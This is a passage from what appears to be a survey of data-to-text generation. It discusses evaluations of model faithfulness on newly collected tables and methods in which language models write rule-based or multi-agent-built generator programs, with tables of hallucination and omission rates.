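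*FreshTab* (2025) found a similar effect with tables collected from Wikipedia over four months in early 2025. Human annotators found no more errors on the new tables than on LoTNLG, an older benchmark, and they found fewer on one version of the new data. Part of the reason was that the models made simpler claims about the new tables, such as which qualifying group France was in, and fewer claims about totals or extremes. The error counts alone therefore don't show whether the models had relied on memorised test data.

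The models also misread how some tables were organised. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at the Sudbury Film Festival, but the table listed only that film's awards. A check for matching names would miss this error, because the claim would be unsupported even if every award it mentioned were in the table.

Neither of the two 2026 studies tested long reports or very large tables. A RotoWire game has several times as many records as one of Eida and colleagues' tables has cells, and summarizing it requires selecting records, doing some arithmetic and staying consistent throughout. Eida and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger or messier tables. High scores on short fact lists are therefore weak evidence of how well models would write long reports like these.

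### Language models that write a generator

A language model can also write a program that produces the texts. The program uses fixed rules and no neural network, so it has no language prior and no memorised facts to add.

Handwritten rule systems still do well on faithfulness. Huidrom and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, found that rule and template systems made the fewest semantic errors overall, while systems based on large language models had a particular problem with superfluous content. In the GEM shared task, people rated a system with only handwritten rules about as highly as the best system for avoiding omissions on DBpedia facts (5.72 versus 5.75), but lowest of all for grammar and fluency. On newly collected Wikidata facts, it scored lower than the best system for avoiding omissions (5.42 versus 6.03) and additions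 (5.00 versus 5.81). A language model could write such rules for each new domain.

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had Llama 3 70B write one rule at a time from WebNLG's training examples. The prompt contained the triples and the reference text, and asked for Python code that would produce the reference but also work for other names and values. For a birthplace and a birth year, such a rule might be

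`f"{person} was born in {year} in {place}."`

A program ran each new rule and accepted it if the result was within a threshold of five single-character edits of the reference. Otherwise, it returned the error to the model for correction. This produced 3,408 rules. Examples invented by the model led to about 110,000 more, but these hardly changed the automatic scores.

To write a text, the system looks for a rule that covers exactly the properties in the input. If there isn't one, it applies the rule that covers the most triples, then repeats this for the rest. If no rule matches a triple, the system outputs its subject, property and object in a row.

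Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, removed the need for reference texts. Their method divides the work among several roles:

1. A test engineer receives the list of properties in the data and writes example inputs, until at least three of them cover each property.
2. A software architect decides which functions the program needs.
3. A software engineer writes them one by one.
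4. An evaluator runs the program on the test inputs and asks a language model whether each text is correct.
5. A code analyst studies the failures and sends the work back for either a new design or changes to particular functions.

The process stops when the program passes every test or the number of rounds reaches a set limit. For WebNLG it produced 16 programs, one for each topic, averaging 168 lines. The version written by GPT-4.1 generated texts for the whole test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a prompted Llama 3.3 70B took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

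Experts checked texts from both methods for errors, using 75 WebNLG inputs for the rules learned from references and 100 for the programs written without them:

| Experiment | System | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With references | Fine-tuned BART | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| With references | Prompted Llama 3 70B | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| With references | Generated rules | 13% | 8% | 13% |
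| Without references | Fine-tuned BART | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Without references | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Without references | Generated programs | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Both approaches produced far fewer hallucinations than fine-tuned BART, but only the programs written without references produced fewer than the prompted model, Llama. Those programs had no hallucinations in 100 texts, but their true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and their five-point lead over Llama could be due to chance. The programs omitted facts as often as Llama did.

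Warczyński and colleagues suggest that their rules did worse than the prompted model because some rules came from references that Llama had invented, and because the code could be wrong. The acceptance test may make noisy references especially harmful. If a reference contains an unsupported fact, a rule can pass only by reproducing it, so the fact could end up in the code and appear in every text the rule produces. WebNLG's references are clean enough for this to be rare, but it could happen often on WikiBio.

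The programs written without references avoid that problem, but they depend on a language model to write the tests and judge the results. Any error the judge misses stays in the program. The programs also failed on some GEM inputs because the dates had a different format. A prompted model would probably have handled those dates, and it is usually more fluent on unfamiliar input. On counterfactual facts, an automatic judge accepted the grammar of 82% of Llama's texts but only 52% of those from the GPT-4.1 programs.

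Because a program has no memorised facts, it can also help to test a judge. Lango and Dušek had Llama 3.3 estimate the share of texts with unsupported facts for the three kinds of GEM input:

| System | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Programs by Qwen 3 235B | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
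| Programs by Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Programs by Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The first row alone doesn't show that Llama replaces false inputs with memorised facts, because the rate also rose for all four sets of programs and at least doubled for three of them. The programs have no memorised facts, so either the swapped names and values caused mistakes in their rules, or the judge marked some faithful sentences as unsupported because they were untrue. Llama's rate rose by much more, so part of its increase may be real. But Llama was also judging its own texts, and the table doesn't separate a real increase from one caused by the judging.

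A programmer can find the cause of an error in a generated program. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 texts, each with one highlighted word, and asked them to find the line of code that produced it. They found the right line every time, in an average of 9.6 seconds. They also corrected all the omissions found in the human evaluation, nearly always in under five minutes each. In Warczyński and colleagues' smaller test, a programmer fixed five hallucinations in an average of three minutes each, without lowering any of the automatic scores. A corrected rule also applies to every later text that uses it.
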